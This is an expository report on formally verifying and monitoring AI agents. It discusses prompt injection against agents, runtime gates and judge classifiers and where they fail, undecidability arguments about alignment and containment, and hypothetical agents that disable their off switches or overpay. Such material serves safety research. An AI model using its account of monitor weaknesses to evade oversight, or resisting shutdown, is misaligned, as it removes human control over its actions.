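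Isabelle/HOL uses simple type theory, which Alonzo Church published in 1940. Its types cannot depend on values, so pay would return a plain number, and a separate theorem would state that total ≤ cap implies total + pay(total, cap, request) ≤ cap. This restriction makes type checking routine. The logic can still quantify over functions and sets, so it can express much more than first-order logic.

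Simple type theory assumes less than Lean does, but enough for most mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simple type theory with an axiom of infinity is consistent exactly when a restricted form of Zermelo's set theory is. Carneiro explains that Lean needs the standard set theory ZFC with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Nothing in A to D comes near the limits of either system. Dependent types can be more convenient for mathematics. For instance, a matrix's type can include its dimensions, whereas Isabelle/HOL users often have to state and prove such facts separately.

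Myreen (2024), in *Introduction to HOL*, notes that Apple and Amazon Web Services (AWS) independently chose Isabelle/HOL to verify low-level code, and stresses how simple its logic is. The companies may have chosen it as much for existing tools and staff as for the logic. AWS also uses Lean to verify software for its access-policy language, Cedar.

### What users gain and lose

The main benefit of dependent types is that a program, its specification and its proof can all be written in one language. The proof about the function pay applies to the code that runs, whereas the Paxos proofs in EPR covered only the protocols' designs. De Moura describes a Lean version of the compression library zlib that an AI system wrote and verified. The theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for every compression level and all data smaller than 1,024³ bytes.

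A simple program can also serve as the specification of a faster one. De Moura wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree. He then asked an AI system for a version that keeps its own list of pending work and for a proof that the two always agree. It returned about 70 lines, and Lean checked the proof.

Requirement D becomes short in this setting:

for all payroll files s and t, and all other inputs x: messages(s, x) = messages(t, x)

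If the assistant's replies are random, the function `messages` can return a probability distribution, and the same formula requires the distributions to be equal. This rules out an assistant that writes "busy month" more often when there are bonuses, though generalised noninterference allows such an assistant. The company could also require that payments stay within the cap whatever function it uses to rank invoices, which means quantifying over functions. Isabelle/HOL can express all three requirements too.

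The main loss is the automatic answer to whether a requirement holds. A failed proof attempt in Lean does not show that the requirement is false, and it usually gives no counterexample, whereas an SMT solver can find one such as the two simultaneous payments of 600. Lean and Isabelle have tools that test particular cases for counterexamples, but finding none does little to show that the requirement is true.

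Still, investigating a failure can be informative. De Moura recounts how the mathematician Terence Tao found a mistake in his own published paper when a Lean command for linear arithmetic could not complete a step. The step needed n − 3 to be positive, but Tao had assumed only that n was greater than 2.

Proofs also need maintenance. People usually write a script of commands that search for a proof, and a new version of a command may no longer find it. A saved proof avoids this because checking it involves no search, but it may stop working if the definitions change. In another of de Moura's examples, Tao describes changing a constant in a theorem from 12 to 11. About 90 per cent of the thousands of lines of proof still worked, and the rest needed repair.

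### Requirement E

E says that any program the assistant writes or launches must also obey A to D. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary programs. The company can avoid the question by launching a program only if it comes with a proof, an idea that George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. Suppose the company has defined Program, a type of programs in some language, and Obeys, a precise statement of A to D for one program:

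```lean
structure Vetted where
  prog  : Program
  proof : Obeys prog   -- a proof that prog obeys A to D

theorem launched_programs_obey (v : Vetted) : Obeys v.prog :=
  v.proof
```

If the launcher accepts only members of Vetted, every program it launches obeys A to D, and the proof of this is a single term. The difficult work shifts to whoever writes each program, here the assistant, because the writer must supply a proof that the program obeys A to D. Programmers do similar work when Lean requires a proof that a recursive function terminates. The launcher will reject some harmless programs because nobody has proved them harmless. It can also reject any program whose proof takes too long to check, so the undecidability of Lean's type checking may prevent the company from running a useful program but does not let a harmful one through.

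Alternatively, the company could restrict the assistant to writing programs in a small language whose only payment instruction, `pay`, is applied to a shared running total. It could then prove once, by induction on how programs run, that every program in the language respects the cap. De Moura describes proofs of this kind for Radix, a small language with 16 rules for how its programs run. They show that five compiler optimisations preserve the behaviour of every Radix program.

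Under either approach, Obeys has to require that a launched program launch others only through the same launcher. It also has to cover shared totals and shared files, including those that other programs can change, because programs that each obey a requirement alone can break it together. For example, two programs that each count only their own payments could together exceed the cap. One program could also copy the payroll file into a shared folder, and another, which never opens the payroll file, could send the copy to an outsider.

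The proofs also depend on an exact definition of what programs in the language do. Writing one is manageable for a language with 16 rules but much harder for the general-purpose languages an assistant would normally use, though it is possible for parts of some of them. According to de Moura, a Microsoft project uses Lean and a tool called Aeneas to verify the Rust code of the cryptographic library SymCrypt as its engineers wrote it.

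## Do undecidability theorems show that AI alignment cannot be verified?

Since 2021 several papers have argued from computability theory that nobody can verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend. They rely on Rice's theorem or similar arguments. Rice's theorem is also why the payments company cannot check requirement E for arbitrary programs. The basic undecidability proofs are correct, but they concern algorithms that must give the right answer for every program. They do not support the conclusions that some of the papers draw about individual systems.

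### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice considered properties that depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof generalises the argument about requirement B, in which an assistant runs a program Q and then exceeds the cap. If a program that runs forever without output has the property, the assistant runs Q and then behaves like some program that lacks it. If a program that runs forever without output lacks the property, the assistant runs Q and then behaves like some program that has it. Either way, deciding whether the assistant has the property would reveal whether Q halts.

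Rice's theorem does not cover properties that depend on how a program arrives at its output, and some of these are decidable. For instance, an algorithm can decide whether a program answers every request within a million steps. In that time the program can read at most a million symbols of the request, so there are finitely many cases to try. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) develops a formal theory of traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an algorithm could recognise them.

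### Harm and containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves directly that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will harm people when it runs on given data. The proof uses a program, HaltHarm, that takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then does something harmful. HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T halts on I, so an algorithm that could always predict harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

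"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" defines a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. The paper assumes that such a machine can simulate any Turing machine and has at least one harmful action available. It concludes that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

This definition requires the control to allow every harmless action. A control that also blocks some harmless actions does not have to solve the halting problem, and most real safeguards are of this kind.

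A particular system's safety can be decidable even if the system can simulate any Turing machine. The monitor on payments enforces requirement B whatever programs the assistant runs. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. The payments example counts against this argument, because such a system may be unpredictable in many respects and still provably keep to the cap.

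HaltHarm shows that even one fixed program can raise an undecidable class of questions, with one question for each input. But it is easy to tell that HaltHarm is unsafe to deploy, because it does harm whenever T halts.

### A program that consults its own verifier

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people have already defined good behaviour. A "judge" function takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge returns true for its output on every input.

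Suppose a verifier could correctly classify every model as aligned or misaligned. Melo and colleagues describe a model that contains a copy of the verifier and of its own code. The model runs the verifier on itself, then gives an unacceptable output if the result is "aligned" and an acceptable one if the result is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier exists.

A similar trick produces a program that respects the cap but cannot be proved to do so in a given proof system. For any proof system that never proves a falsehood about programs, we can write a program that searches for a proof in that system that the program itself respects the cap, and overpays if it finds one. Such a proof would prove a falsehood, so none exists. The program therefore searches forever and never overpays, but the system cannot prove this. Our argument assumes that the system is sound,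 which the system itself cannot prove. A company would have no reason to run such a program.

Melo and colleagues stress that their undecidability result concerns arbitrary models. They do not conclude that aligned AI is impossible, and they recommend building systems from parts and operations already proved safe. Their revised version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), also argues that AI systems should be guaranteed to halt. A neural network with a fixed input of L bits always halts, so a program can in principle test it on all 2ᴸ inputs. An agent that runs the network in a loop may never halt, so they suggest adding a counter that eventually forces the agent to stop.

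A guarantee that a program halts does not make its alignment decidable. For example, a program might read a number n, run another program Q for n steps, and do something unsafe, such as overpaying, if Q has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe for all n exactly when Q never halts, so deciding whether it is safe would require solving the halting problem. Decidability requires a fixed limit on the running time or the input size, and even then trying every case may take far too long.

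Melo and colleagues also propose an easier method, running the judge on each output and replacing any unacceptable one with a safe default. This works for any model that halts, however complicated, and nobody has to verify the model. It does require a computable judge that people can trust.

### Modified agents and time limits

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) studies corrigible agents, which shut down when asked, do not interfere with their off switches, and create only successors that behave the same way. An attacker might replace such an agent's values, so Nayebi asks whether a verifier could check an arbitrary agent after an attack.

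If there is no limit on how long agents run, no algorithm can determine for every agent whether it will ever misbehave. For any program P, we can build an agent that idles until P halts and then disables its off switch. This agent misbehaves if and only if P halts, so an algorithm that could check every agent would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A search will eventually find any violation that can occur, but no algorithm can confirm the safety of every safe agent. Nayebi shows that the problem remains undecidable even if the verifier can consult an oracle that answers some undecidable questions, as long as the agents can consult it too.

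Nayebi argues that checking becomes tractable when the number of steps is fixed. The verifier simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to protect private data, and reports "safe" if the estimated probability of a violation is below one quarter. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass, although Nayebi presents this as a test of whether the probability is exactly zero.

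A fast test for exactly zero risk would be surprising. An agent could pick random truth values for the variables of a propositional formula and misbehave if they satisfy it. Its risk is zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the test would also solve SAT in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does. Sampling can provide a statistical guarantee instead. If a company simulates its assistant in about 3,000 independent runs and sees no violation, and nobody adds noise to the results, it can be 95 per cent confident that the risk per run is below one in a thousand. This confidence extends to the real assistant only if the simulation resembles the conditions in which the assistant will work.

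### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that undecidability remains a problem even though real computers have finite memory. AGI here means a system that can run any program and modify itself without restriction.

Part of his argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order formulas that are true in every finite interpretation. For any Turing machine, one can write a formula that describes a run from a starting tape to a halt, with a rule for each step. Some finite interpretation satisfies this formula exactly when the machine halts. The formula's negation is therefore true in every finite interpretation exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can list the machines that never halt.

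Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a program can check any one finite system, but that nobody can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations. Trakhtenbrot's theorem, however, rules out only a procedure that works for all formulas, and a particular formula can still be easy to prove. For example, the policy about finance staff implies requirement A in every finite interpretation, and the proof takes a few lines. Padon and colleagues' proofs of the Paxos protocols likewise hold for any number of computers.

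He argues that checking a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard, and that if P and PSPACE differ, some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and a procedure can be slower than polynomial and still sub-exponential. He also asserts without proof that specifications for AGI need a logic expressive enough to cause this difficulty. Even if they do, PSPACE-hardness describes the worst case. Verifying LTL formulas is also PSPACE-complete, and engineers do it routinely.

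The second half of the paper concerns systems that modify themselves. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for certain ways of modifying programs, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modification leaves its safety status unchanged. From this he infers that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing could have a lasting safety certificate.

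His own example contradicts this inference. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the modification makes it run forever on every input except 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct for these programs. The undecidability comes entirely from programs whose current safety is unknown.

A system can also keep changing and remain certified if it accepts only new versions that come with a proof, like the launcher for requirement E. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such proofs but considers requiring them a sacrifice, because the system must forgo safe actions that it cannot prove safe. That is a real loss, but the system can still keep learning.

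He is right that testing a system on finitely many inputs can miss a violation on another input. But he extends this to every verifier that finishes in finite time, and a verifier can also read the program, not just test it. Lean accepts the proof that the function `pay` respects the cap for every amount, without running `pay` on any of them. He also argues that only another AGI could supervise an AGI, and that this supervisor would itself need supervision, and so on without end. But a supervisor that checks proofs can be much less capable than the system that finds them.

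### Systems built to be verified

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that engineers study particular programs and can write them to be easier to verify. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Engineers could also, in principle, build an AI system that never runs arbitrary programs.

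Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligent machine would not belong to one. They say people would want it to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so it would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. The input is a bigger problem than the language, because a proof about the machine's effects needs a model of the world it acts on. The language is not a serious obstacle, since engineers have verified an operating system written in a general one.

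Current AI systems raise the same difficulty, and they were not designed with proofs in mind. Training adjusts a network's parameters to improve its performance, and usually does not favour networks that are easy to verify. Many agents also write and run their own code, contrary to CSER's suggestion. The payments assistant sends messages to suppliers' computers, where a harmless-looking message might trigger an unknown bug. To rule that out, the company would need a model of software it has never seen. CSER also warns that AI systems may remain hard to predict in practice.

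Nayebi's design for a corrigible agent shows how the difficulty can return when the agent is a trained network. The agent has five separate objectives: deferring to people, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. He weights them so that, in a one-round game, an agent that maximises the total always waits for human approval. If the agent learns the objectives from data, he can still bound the probability of a violation, but only by assuming a limit on the learning error in every possible history. Verifying a trained network this way would require establishing that limit, which cannot be done by testing a sample of histories.

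### What an auditor could promise

Suppose a regulator wants a program that reads the code of any AI system and decides whether it could ever break a given rule about its outputs. The program must always answer, never approve an unsafe system and never reject a safe one. If the systems' inputs and running time are unlimited, Rice's theorem implies that no such program exists for any rule that some systems obey and others break.

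The regulator could still have an auditor that never approves an unsafe system, if it accepts that the auditor will sometimes reject a safe one. Like the launcher for requirement E, the auditor could approve only systems that come with a proof it can check. How many useful systems would pass depends on how developers build them and how good they are at finding proofs. Rice's theorem does not show that a particular language model would fail the audit, but nobody has yet produced a checkable proof of safety for a model of the size that companies now deploy.

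## Which policy languages for AI agents can be analysed automatically?

Since nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, many developers monitor its actions. They put a program, here called a gate, between the model and its tools. The model proposes a tool call, such as a payment, and the gate checks the call against a written policy before letting it through. Dantas and colleagues consider this kind of runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

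Checking one call against a policy is usually quick, but analysing the policy itself can be much harder. Before deploying a new version of a policy, a company may want to know whether the new version permits anything the old one did not, or whether some rule can never apply. Whether a program can always answer such questions depends on what the policy language lets people write.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

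Amazon Web Services developed Cedar to control access to cloud applications, not for AI agents. But a tool call fits its format, in which a "principal" asks to perform an action on a resource. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the language with a to-do list application. The first rule below comes from that paper, and the second is our version of requirement A.

```
// Interns can't create lists.
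forbid(
  principal in Team::"interns",
  action == Action::"CreateList",
  resource == Application::"TinyTodo");

// Nobody approves a payment that they requested.
forbid(principal, action == Action::"Approve", resource)
when { resource is Payment && resource.requester == principal };
```

Cedar denies any request that no "permit" rule covers, and a "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. However, Cedar ignores a rule that raises an error, so a faulty "forbid" rule has no effect (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). A separate validator catches most such errors before the policy goes into use.

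To compare two policies, Cedar's tools translate them into an SMT formula that has a solution exactly when one policy allows a request that the other denies. Cutler and colleagues imagine a developer who merges two rules, one that lets all users create lists and see their own, and the rule above about interns. The merged rule stops interns from creating lists or seeing their own. The solver reveals the mistake by returning an example in which an intern called Aaron asks to see his own lists. In Cutler and colleagues' experiments, translating and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

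The solver can always answer because Cedar's designers left out quantifiers, general loops and stored state, and allowed numbers to be multiplied only by constants. A team can belong to another team, but never to itself, even indirectly. The solver needs this rule, but stating it for all teams requires a quantifier, which makes the problem undecidable. Cutler and colleagues observed that a policy refers to only finitely many people, teams and resources, so it is enough to state the rule for those.

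Requirement B illustrates the effect of these omissions. Cedar does not store earlier payments, so the application has to keep each recipient's running total and supply it with every request. The solver treats this total as an arbitrary number, so it cannot detect that the application has added it up wrongly.

### Permissions that change during a task

An agent's permissions may have to change as it works. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task and updates it along the way. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes to allow the Slack tool as well. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model narrows the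 new rule to:

```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }
```

Attackers can hide instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. These instructions might lead the model to propose a policy update that adds a harmful permission. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver to check whether the new policy would allow any tool call that the old one would not. If there is no such call, the update takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval, so the set of permitted calls never grows without approval.

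This comparison is decidable largely because Progent's conditions have no arithmetic or quantifiers and cannot refer to earlier calls. They can compare values, look them up in a list and match text against a pattern. Shi and colleagues attribute the decidability to the policies being symbolic, but that cannot be the whole reason, because formulas with unrestricted multiplication are symbolic too. The same limits on conditions prevent a fixed Progent rule from expressing B. The model could lower the permitted amount after each payment, but then enforcing B would depend on the model's arithmetic.

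On AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Only 6 per cent of the policy updates were expansions that needed approval. In the main experiment the system approved them all automatically, so the low attack rate is evidence that the model wrote good rules, but little evidence of whether the solver's check is useful. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

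### Rules that call ordinary code

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) puts almost no limit on what a rule's conditions can express. Each rule consists of a trigger, some conditions and a response. For example, one rule applies before any bank transfer. If the condition `!is_to_family_member` holds, meaning that the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent must ask the user to confirm.

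Each condition in AgentSpec is a Python function, written by a developer or a language model, that can read the whole run so far. AgentSpec can therefore express B and the first half of C, that no payment precedes its approval. But by Rice's theorem, no program can determine in general which calls a Python function will accept, and AgentSpec has no tool for comparing policies.

Automatic analysis matters most when a model writes the rules. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a model had to write a rule to prevent a household robot from pouring liquids dangerously. The model's rule banned all pouring, including watering plants. If the rule were in a language like Cedar, a solver could show that it allows no pouring. With AgentSpec, somebody has to notice the problem by reading or testing the code.

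Much simpler checks can still find many mistakes. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into rules for tool calls and compares the names in each rule with the tools' published descriptions. This comparison catches, for example, a condition on an argument that the tool does not have, which would block the tool permanently. The checks need no solver and take milliseconds, yet they repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop.

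### Rules about earlier calls

Some languages let rules specify the order of events. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system whose rules can require one call to come before another. Under one rule, the agent may look up an order only after identifying the customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. The first half of C has the same form.

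An SMT solver checks whether the record of earlier calls would still satisfy every rule with the proposed call added. If not, the model has to generate a different call. On a benchmark of customer service tasks, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5, and the share of tasks it completed within the rules rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. Comparing two such policies would be a much larger problem, because it would involve every possible run rather than the single run so far that the solver checks here.

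In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write policies in Lean, with operators for "previously", "once" and "since". They proved that their policy evaluator always matches a separate definition of the policies' meaning in temporal logic, so LeanGuard needs no new proof for each call. Unlike Cedar, LeanGuard blocks a call if evaluating a relevant rule raises an error. The conditions are ordinary Lean definitions, so people can try to prove any statement about a policy, but no program is guaranteed to determine whether the statement is true.

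In one benchmark, agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it. In a second benchmark, the agents' success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent with LeanGuard. The language's expressiveness probably did not cause this drop, because the policy in that test did not permit the agents to change anything. In the telecom tasks, which required no changes, the success rate stayed the same. The gate also had to block general shell commands, because it could not model their effects. The payments company would have the same problem with requirement E, since a shell command can launch any program.

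### What a gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies a gate can enforce when it has to decide before an irreversible action. Fred Schneider had shown in 2000 that a monitor that watches a program and can stop it can enforce only safety properties, in the technical sense.

Ray models a gate as an automaton with finitely many states, a few registers that can store data such as a customer's identity, and counters, possibly a separate one for each recipient. The gate enforces a policy if it never lets a violation through and never interferes with a run that obeys the policy. Ray proves that, if every condition is evaluated correctly, such a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and an automaton of this kind can recognise the finite histories that do not yet violate it.

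If both hold, the gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would put the automaton in a bad state. If the policy is not a safety property, some run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still continue into a run that complies. The gate must not interfere with compliant runs, so it has to allow every action in the violating run.

No gate can enforce the policy "every payment is eventually confirmed", for example. The gate has to allow the first payment, because a confirmation may follow. If none does, the gate cannot take the payment back. Blocking all payments would prevent violations, but it would also interfere with runs in which every payment is confirmed.

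Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied more powerful monitors, called edit automata, that can hold an action back and release it later. Such a monitor can enforce the policy by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. This works if a manager confirms the payment, but not if the bank confirms it only after receiving it.

A deadline would turn the policy into a safety property, but this may not help in practice. Ray's theorem assumes that the gate can block every event, and a gate cannot block the passage of time.

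### Why counters make the difference

A gate can be easy to run even when its policy cannot be analysed automatically. Ray considers whether a policy ever forbids anything, which is about the simplest question to ask of it. This question is undecidable if policies can use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

Ray builds a policy about an action called "tick" from one of Minsky's two-counter machines. At each tick, the gate's automaton carries out one of the machine's instructions, and its only bad state is the one in which the machine halts. The policy therefore forbids something exactly when the machine halts, and the halting problem for two-counter machines is undecidable. The policy is still easy to enforce, because the gate only has to carry out the next instruction and block a tick that would reach the bad state.

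The question becomes decidable, and is in PSPACE, if Ray restricts the counters in three ways: they never go down, rules compare them only with constants, and an action that names a recipient affects only that recipient's counters. A fixed number of counters for the whole system is also allowed. This fragment covers authentication before access, spending caps, quotas, and a ban on sending anything after a user revokes permission.

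A policy might cap total payments to each recipient at 1,000. A total above 1,000 can never come back down, so the analysis can treat all such totals as one value. That leaves 1,002 values, the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 and "more". There may be any number of recipients, but each violation depends only on the payments to one of them, so the analysis needs to follow only one recipient. The result is a finite graph, which may be exponentially large, but a program can search it without storing all of it.

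Ray enforces requirement B's daily cap by keeping a separate counter for each combination of recipient and day, so it doesn't need to reset the totals every midnight. A trusted clock supplies the date.

Some ordinary rules fall outside the fragment. If refunds reduce a recipient's total, the counter can go down. A rule that payments to a supplier must never exceed the supplier's invoices compares two totals that only rise, but their difference can go down. With such rules, the company is no longer guaranteed an answer for every policy it might write.

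### Rules that depend on a classifier

All these results assume that the conditions in a rule are evaluated correctly. Ray illustrates where this is unrealistic with the rule "never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list". A program can look up the recipient, but only a fallible classifier can judge whether a message contains personal data. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language that includes such conditions directly. Its rules specify permitted sequences of tool calls and can contain conditions in ordinary English that a language model evaluates.

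A solver can analyse a policy that relies on a classifier by treating the classifier's answer as an unknown yes or no. It might prove that two versions of the policy are equivalent whatever the classifier answers, but it cannot prove that no personal data leaves the company.

The classifiers in Ray's experiments, called judges, are mostly language models that give each proposed action a risk score. The gate blocks actions that score at or above a threshold, so a lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions. The information available about an action limits how good the tradeoff between these two errors can be, and no wrapper or combination of judges using the same information can beat that limit.

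To keep the miss rate below a target, one can choose the threshold from a sample of known violations. Ray multiplies the target by the number of violations plus one, rounds down to a whole number k, and uses the kth lowest score as the threshold. If k is zero, the only safe choice is to block everything. Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 35 of them violations, and used half of the data to set each threshold. With a target of 5 per cent, all 23 judges blocked everything. The sample was too small for any other result, however good the judge, because half of the data contains at most 18 violations and 5 per cent of 19 is less than one, which makes k zero.

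With a target of 10 per cent, the threshold is the lowest score of any violation in the sample. At that threshold, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of harmless instructions. Ray's basic method needs more data for longer tasks because it divides the target by the number of steps. If the 5 per cent target applies to a whole task of 20 steps, the company would need at least 399 known violations to avoid blocking everything. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this division but requires a sample of complete tasks that resemble future ones. With either method, the guarantee no longer holds if attackers adapt to the judge.

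Ray also tested gates on a working agent, with 949 episodes for each setting. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 45 episodes. A small judge reduced this to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of the agent's proposed calls, and the agent's task success rate fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. More than half of the episodes were office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a gate, so blocking calls there had no benefit. A more permissive gate blocked 12 per cent of calls and left 30 successful attacks, but this reduction was not statistically significant across the different kinds of task.

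Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. When Ray reran 389 of the episodes with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it. A judge's accuracy on a fixed list of actions therefore does not determine how well a gate will work in use.

Ray recommends using, where possible, rules whose conditions a program can check exactly. For requirement D, the company could forbid all messages to outsiders once the assistant has opened the payroll file. This rule needs one yes-or-no flag, so it belongs to the decidable fragment. It guarantees D if the assistant cannot learn the file's contents in any other way and remembers nothing from earlier sessions, because the assistant then sends every message to outsiders before the file can affect it. However, once the assistant has opened the file, it cannot send a supplier even a receipt until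 the next session.

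## What language would a general requirement of no harm need?

A gate checks an AI system's own actions, but requirement F, that the assistant cause no serious harm, concerns what happens in the world afterwards. Suppose the assistant withholds a payment because it wrongly judges the invoice to be forged. The supplier stops delivering insulin to the company's clinic, and a patient becomes seriously ill. The assistant has obeyed requirements A to E, and a gate would have had nothing to block because the assistant made no tool call.

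### From outputs to outcomes

Dalrymple and colleagues intend their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, to cover requirements like F. They point out that a verifier needs a world model to check what a system's outputs lead to, and can otherwise check only how the outputs relate to the inputs. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overestimate the range of what may happen. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification in the model, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does. Some estimates also qualify, if they approach such a limit as the verifier computes for longer. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect.

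Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7. The right-hand column below gives our reading of what each level requires of a language.

| Level | Specification | Demands on the language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system | None |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets | No formal language, so nothing to prove |
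| 3 | Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as A to D | Relations, sums, order in time, comparison of runs |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks decide what counts as, say, "harm" | Probability, and networks as conditions |
| 5 | A formula that AI systems assemble from parts, all of which people audit | Parts that combine predictably and that people can read |
| 6 | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties, such as F | Probability, other uncertainty, continuous change, causation, preferences |
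| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | All of the above, and a complete account of human values |

The scale ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by their expressive power. Levels 5 and 6 could use the same language and differ only in who writes the specification. At level 4, F can be a very short statement, such as "the probability of harm is below one in a million", with a trained network as the test for harm. But a proof would then show only that the network rarely reports harm.

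### Writing F as a formula

If we leave "harm" undefined for the moment, F might become:

for every model m in M: P(harm within a year if the assistant acts) ≤ P(harm within a year if it does nothing) + ε

Here m supplies the probabilities, M is a set of models the company considers possible, and ε is the extra risk it accepts. The formula limits the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual", as Ammann suggests in *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan of a British research programme.

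The formula needs probability, which several temporal logics can express. One of them, PCTL, can state that harm occurs within 365 steps with probability at most 0.001. A program can check in polynomial time whether a finite model with known probabilities satisfies a PCTL formula. The limit ε also matters because it avoids an open-ended goal such as "as little harm as possible". Dalrymple and colleagues exclude such goals because they want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely, which relieves the pressure to keep optimising.

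The requirement uses the set M because the company does not know all the probabilities. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) gives an example in which a robot tries to move forward, and its chance of success lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. If it tries twice, its chance of succeeding both times is between 0.36 and 0.81. The possible distributions over its final position form a triangle, which is an example of a credal set. A safety proof has to hold for the worst distribution in the set. If the company knows only that a late payment makes a supplier stop deliveries between 1 and 10 per cent of the time, the proof has to hold at every value in that range.

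How soon the patient falls ill depends on blood sugar, which changes continuously, so a detailed model would use differential equations. Even simple ones can have exponentials and sines as solutions, and exact questions about such models may fall outside decidable arithmetic.

The requirement involves causation because it compares what the assistant does with doing nothing. Like requirement D, it compares two runs, but the model also has to specify which chance events stay the same in both. In the insulin case, withholding the payment counts as doing nothing, so the two probabilities are equal and the formula gives the strange result that there is no harm. If the company instead compared the assistant with a clerk who pays genuine invoices on time, the same decision would count as harmful. A language that can express one comparison can express the other, so somebody has to choose which to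 use.

People's preferences determine which outcomes are serious enough to count. The company could try to learn these preferences from data, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data would not determine them uniquely. Ammann considers it an open problem to collect and combine the views of everyone a specification affects, including their views on acceptable risk.

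Lean can already state the formula, since it can quantify over models and probability distributions. The company would still have to supply M, ε, the comparison and a definition of harm, even with a more expressive language.

### ARIA's language for world models

Writing large world models directly in Lean would be laborious, so a language designed for them could still help. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to create one. In a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the agency asked teams to define the syntax and meaning of languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates. It hoped to combine their results in a single definition the length of a dissertation.

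The languages should be able to describe systems such as differential equations, games with several players, and programs that make random choices. Models should allow for probability, several possible behaviours with no probabilities assigned, and incomplete descriptions. People should be able to combine different kinds of model, for instance by running two systems side by side or letting one set the parameters of another. The languages should also handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box.

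For specifications, ARIA proposed a fairly simple core of linear inequalities between the probabilities of conditions at different times, joined by "and" and "or", with "for all" in front. The company could write, for example, that a supplier's probability of insolvency on day 30 is at most its probability on day 0 plus 0.001. ARIA suggested that a richer probabilistic temporal logic might be added later or used instead. It defined correctness to mean that, for every model in a class, the probability of harmful outcomes stays within a limit set by society.

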